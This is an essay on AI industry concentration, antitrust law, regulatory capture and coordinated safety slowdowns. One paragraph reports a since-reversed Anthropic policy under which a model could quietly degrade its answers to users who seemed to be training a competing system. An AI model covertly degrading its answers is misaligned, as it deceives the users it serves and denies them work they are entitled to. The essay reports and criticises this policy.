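The American railroads show how a bust can lead to consolidation. After the financial panic of 1893, companies that operated about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt. Bankers led by J. P. Morgan reorganised many of them into larger systems, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two thirds of the track. Something similar could happen in AI because, according to AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, the largest technology companies can afford short-term losses while they wait for long-term gains. In a bust, OpenAI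 and Anthropic would still owe some of these companies money for cloud computing, which would make those companies obvious buyers.

A bust would reduce both the number of developers and the money available to them, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model each change makes a crowded race less dangerous. But the survivors would be the companies with the most cash, whether or not they were careful. Keeley's account of banks also suggests that a developer close to failure, with little future profit to protect, would be tempted to gamble on a hasty release.

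The outcome would depend largely on how long the weak developers struggled before somebody bought them. Regulators could influence it by attaching safety conditions to the takeovers. If a company would fail anyway and has no buyer less harmful to competition, American, EU and British authorities can all approve a merger they would otherwise block, so they would have some bargaining power.

### Power in a few companies

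The main political objection is that nobody elected the people who would control the remaining developers. Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks, makes this case in his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but he opposes a response in which a handful of private companies decide who may work on the best models and which research they may pursue.

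Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen the model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. Konwinski sees a larger problem in the company's assumption that the decision was its to make. He adds that many leaders of the frontier labs are thoughtful, but "good intentions are not a governance system".

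Konwinski also argues that concentration makes AI less safe. Medicine and aviation improved because people outside the responsible organisations could find mistakes, but most university researchers cannot work with the most advanced AI systems. He proposes a research commons, a shared institution with enough computing power for outside scientists to do frontier research, funded by governments, charities and companies. He cites the internet as a precedent. Telecommunications and computing companies had every reason to close it, but engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee kept it open.

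One reply is that power in AI may concentrate anyway. Konwinski himself says that a new frontier model costs billions of dollars and concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the largest labs. Preventing three companies from becoming two would not return universities to frontier research. The commons would also add another developer, which makes the race more dangerous in most models of it. It might still help if it were a cautious public project of the kind that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe. Its openness could also weaken the race, as in Gan's ideal case of full publication, but would give dangerous knowledge to whoever takes the fewest precautions.

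The disagreement is partly about whether outsiders need their own frontier models to find mistakes or only need access to the companies' models. If the evaluators now starting work inside OpenAI and Anthropic find serious faults that the staff missed, and can publish them over the companies' objections, access may be enough.

Concentrated wealth can also corrupt politics. In *AI's railroad to corruption*, Zuckerman compares the power of the largest AI and cloud companies with the American Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century. In 1872, newspapers revealed that insiders at the Union Pacific railroad's construction company had sold cheap shares to members of Congress, who voted on the railroad's subsidies. Small companies can bribe and lobby too, but many small companies have more trouble agreeing on what to ask for than a few large ones do.

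### Overseeing a small number of developers

The usual reply to worries about concentrated power is that a few large developers are easier to supervise than many small ones. A regulator with 200 inspectors could send 100 to each of two developers, but only 20 to each of ten. The regulator would also have fewer secret projects to look for.

The counterargument is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer who became U.S. attorney general the following year, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress had created five years earlier to regulate the railroads. He said the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though its supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that it would come to take the railroads' side as it grew older.

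Regulatory capture is more likely when a regulator depends on companies for information, expertise and future jobs for its staff, as the FAA partly depended on Boeing. With two developers, nearly everyone who understood frontier models would work for one of those developers or hope to. A government whose army and tax office ran on one developer's model would also find it hard to switch that model off. Bank supervision is a discouraging precedent, because American supervisors had permanent teams inside the biggest banks before the 2008 financial crisis and failed to prevent it.

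Having fewer developers makes them easier for a regulator to monitor but harder to overrule. Which effect is larger depends on the regulator's independence. A country could assess this in advance by asking whether the regulator could hire experts at close to industry pay, and whether the government could manage without its main AI supplier for six months. If the answer to both is no, adding inspectors will not help much.

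### Do safety arguments protect incumbents?

In September and October 2026, critics were suspicious of companies that had called for a slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together. In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted more safety rules and an exemption at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". The writer Cory Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, argues that the American giants would love to stop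 competing with one another and be protected from China, and that fear of AI might provide the excuse.

The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown could be very profitable. Suppose four companies each plan to spend $50 billion on a new model, and the four models would leave their market shares unchanged. If they all agree to skip those models, each saves $50 billion. Their customers go another year without a better model and have no other supplier to switch to. A company could sign that agreement purely for safety or purely for profit.

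But a rule isn't bad just because some of its supporters are selfish. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of American laws against Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported for moral reasons and bootleggers supported because they sold alcohol illegally on Sundays. The bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether the Baptists were right. Employees are also calling for a slowdown, and some of them could lose a great deal of money if their company's growth stalled.

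The details of a company's request for regulation are better evidence than the motive behind it. A limit that binds the largest users of computing power, expires on a fixed date and lets outsiders check compliance would burden incumbents, while a licence that requires years of paperwork before anyone may train a model would burden newcomers more. Companies that wanted only safety should accept the limit even if they did not get the licence.

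### How the law treats each route

The legal position depends on which kind of concentration somebody attempts and how many people have to agree to it.

| Route | Main American rule | How the EU or UK differs |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading developers merge | Illegal if it may substantially lessen competition | UK ministers can approve a harmful merger on certain public-interest grounds |
| A company buys a partial stake in a rival | The same rule, with an exemption for passive investment | The EU generally reviews only a change of control, while the UK can review "material influence" |
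| Developers agree to slow down | Probably an illegal limit on output | Companies can argue that benefits to consumers outweigh the harm |
| One investor backs one developer | Generally legal | Broadly similar |
| Investors agree not to fund a developer | Possibly an illegal boycott | Broadly similar |

A merger of leading developers faces the clearest obstacle. The American authorities' 2023 merger guidelines measure concentration by the sum of squared market shares, as the airline study does. The authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and brings the total above 1,800. Five developers with equal shares have a total of 2,000. If two of them merge, the total rises by 800 points to 2,800, so the authorities would presume that the merger is harmful.

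The companies could try to rebut that presumption, but a general appeal to the public good would probably fail. In a 1963 case about two Philadelphia banks, the Supreme Court ruled that a merger that substantially lessens competition is illegal even if its overall social and economic effects might be beneficial. The companies would do better to argue that safety is part of a product's quality and that the merger would improve it, but they would need evidence of that improvement.

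British law explicitly allows ministers to approve a merger on public-interest grounds even if it may reduce competition. In 2008 the competition authority warned that Lloyds TSB's takeover of its rival bank HBOS might substantially reduce competition, but ministers made financial stability a public-interest ground and approved the deal. They could in principle add AI safety as another ground. The precedent is discouraging because the merged bank soon needed about £20 billion of public money.

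### What happened to earlier AI partnerships

Partial stakes have met much less resistance. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed several arrangements between large technology companies and AI developers and blocked none of them.

| Arrangement | CMA decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft hires most of Inflection's staff and licenses its technology | Cleared, September 2024 | It counted as a merger but was unlikely to harm competition much |
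| Amazon invests in Anthropic | No investigation, September 2024 | Anthropic did too little business in the UK |
| Google invests in Anthropic | No investigation, November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft invests in OpenAI | No investigation, March 2025 | Microsoft had influence but had not gained control |

The European Commission also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI. In January 2025, US FTC staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and talent, and could give the investors sensitive information about competitors, but they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. In its case against Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department initially wanted Google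 to sell its stake in Anthropic, but dropped that demand in March 2025.

Authorities have therefore been most willing to tolerate concentration through shared ownership. The Inflection decision also affects hiring, because a company that hires most of a rival's staff at once may have carried out a merger, even though an individual engineer can change jobs without anyone's permission.

These decisions are a poor guide to what would happen if the investors used their stakes to slow AI down. They were based mostly on how little control the investors had, and an investor would need control to restrain a developer. American law also forbids the same person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies, which removes one obvious way to coordinate them.

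### What developers may already do together

Developers could also cooperate while keeping separate owners. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Nicholas Felstead, 2025) lists several ways to do this, including testing each other's models, reporting near-misses, sharing computing power for safety work and jointly building models for use in tests. Some of this cooperation already happens through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

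Under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against anticompetitive agreements, courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks most safety cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge, but that uncertainty may deter companies from trying. This may be why OpenAI and Anthropic used only models that were already public when they evaluated each other's models in 2025. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, agrees that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about an antitrust exemption implies.

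Felstead describes a scheme in which a developer tells its competitors when a model fails a safety threshold, and all of them stop similar work until they have dealt with the danger. This kind of joint pause may be the most useful form of cooperation, but a court could easily see it as competitors agreeing to produce less. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with another project and assist it raised a related problem. OpenAI could have stopped competing on its own, but assisting the project would have required the other developer's agreement, and that agreement might have been illegal.

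Felstead proposes two changes to legislation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees that courts will judge joint research by the rule of reason, and it can limit a successful plaintiff to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But the law excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could allow such restrictions when they respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and remain open to review. It could also exempt the sharing of information about dangerous models from antitrust law, as it did for information about cyberattacks in 2015.

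The authorities could act without Congress by replacing the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, or by telling companies in advance whether a particular plan looks legal. In March 2026 Felstead saw some hope in Ferguson's vote against the withdrawal. Ferguson's remarks in September make an exemption look less likely, although he could oppose one and still favour guidance.

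Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. One doubted that the authorities may weigh safety against competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The argument for concentrating AI development is similar, and a lawyer defending a pause would have to explain the difference.

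European law leaves more room for such a defence. The EU permits an agreement that restricts competition if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. British law has a similar test, and in 2023 the CMA said that companies cooperating against climate change could count benefits to all British consumers, not just their own customers. But the EU also punishes agreements to hold technology back. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions more thoroughly than the law required.

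### A lawsuit and regular meetings

An American court may have to rule on an AI slowdown before Congress does. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) over an alleged agreement to improve their products more slowly (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on executives' public statements. It contains no leaked documents and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

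The plaintiffs treat the first statement as an offer and the second as an acceptance. The companies can answer that cooperating on safety differs from agreeing on a speed. If each had slowed down for its own reasons, even after watching the others, it would have broken no law. Anthropic's six-week delay is easier to defend because Amodei announced it without making it depend on anyone else.

In the White House accord, signed eleven days after the lawsuit began, the companies promised to meet regularly about safety standards, which makes the boundary more important. Comparing test methods at these meetings should be fairly safe legally, but comparing release dates, prices or planned chip purchases would not be. A discussion of when a model will be ready for testing can easily turn into one about when it will go on sale.

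The president's signature does not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies, ruling that officials' knowledge and tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme did not make it legal. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump said he would name somebody to oversee the accord and suggested that about ten people would do so. Supervision could discourage illegal conversations between the companies, but only a law can exempt those conversations from antitrust rules. The Defense Production Act already allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, with officials present and a legal defence for companies that follow the rules. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

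Companies can also use standards to exclude competitors. In 1980, makers of steel tubing for electrical wires recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic tubing. They won by 394 votes to 390, and the Supreme Court later held that the company behind the effort could be liable. If the accord's signatories agreed at their meetings on a safety standard that only they could afford to meet, a smaller developer could bring a similar claim.

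### One investor and many

Courts normally leave an investor free to fund Anthropic and refuse to fund OpenAI, but the same refusal can be illegal if several investors agree on it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. A developer that one investor rejects can usually find another, but it may have to close if all of them agree to reject it. If ten investors each have a 30% chance of funding a developer and decide independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 97%. That falls to 30% if they all follow one joint decision with the same 30% chance of approval.

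Investors may pool their money to fund a company they like, but they take a legal risk if they promise one another not to fund its competitors. The law is less clear when they make that promise to the company itself. Reuters reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had asked investors in its latest round not to back five rivals, including Anthropic and xAI. A court would probably judge such a condition by the rule of reason and ask how much of the available capital it kept from rivals. That share can be large when a few investors provide most of the capital.

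An investor acting alone stays within the law but may achieve little, because other investors can fund the developers it rejects. Shareholders who already own several competitors do not have that problem, but they could face a lawsuit like one over coal. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shares in competing coal producers to push for lower output for climate reasons. The companies denied this, and in August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to continue.

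American merger law exempts shares bought purely as an investment, provided the owner does not use them to reduce competition. A fund that owned parts of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could rely on that exemption while it stayed passive. If it began to affect the race by pressing all three to slow down, it could lose the exemption.
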